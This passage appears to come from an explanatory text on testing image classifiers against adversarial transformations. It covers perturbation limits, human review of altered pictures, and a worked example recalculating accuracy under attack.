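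A limit on roughness, meaning how much neighbouring movements differ, works better. Moving one pixel's worth of mass by one place while its neighbour stays put is almost six times as rough as a 10-degree rotation. But a smooth movement can turn a 6 into a 9 or raise the corners of a mouth. The limit excludes one kind of unnatural change, and reviewers have to find the harmful changes that remain.

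The most practical choice is a separate limit for each transformation. Reviewers can then judge rotated pictures without comparing a tilt with an enlargement on a single scale. A service can also set one limit for photographs and another for text or symbols.

Limits set for each edit separately don't cover combinations of edits. If a rotation and a rescaling each change 5% of decisions, but on different pictures, applying both may change about 10%. Reviewers should therefore judge some pictures with several edits at their limits. A service still needs a Wasserstein test for local movements that aren't on its list of edits.

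Reviewers should judge the altered images that the search finds, mixed with unaltered controls. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 pictures that it labels correctly when unaltered, and reviewers say that 60 of those 300 altered pictures should be classified differently. Only 240 are confirmed failures, so accuracy under attack rises from 70% to 76%. A longer search might still find a damaging change that reviewers accept for some of the other 60, so the tester should search again on those pictures before reporting the higher figure.
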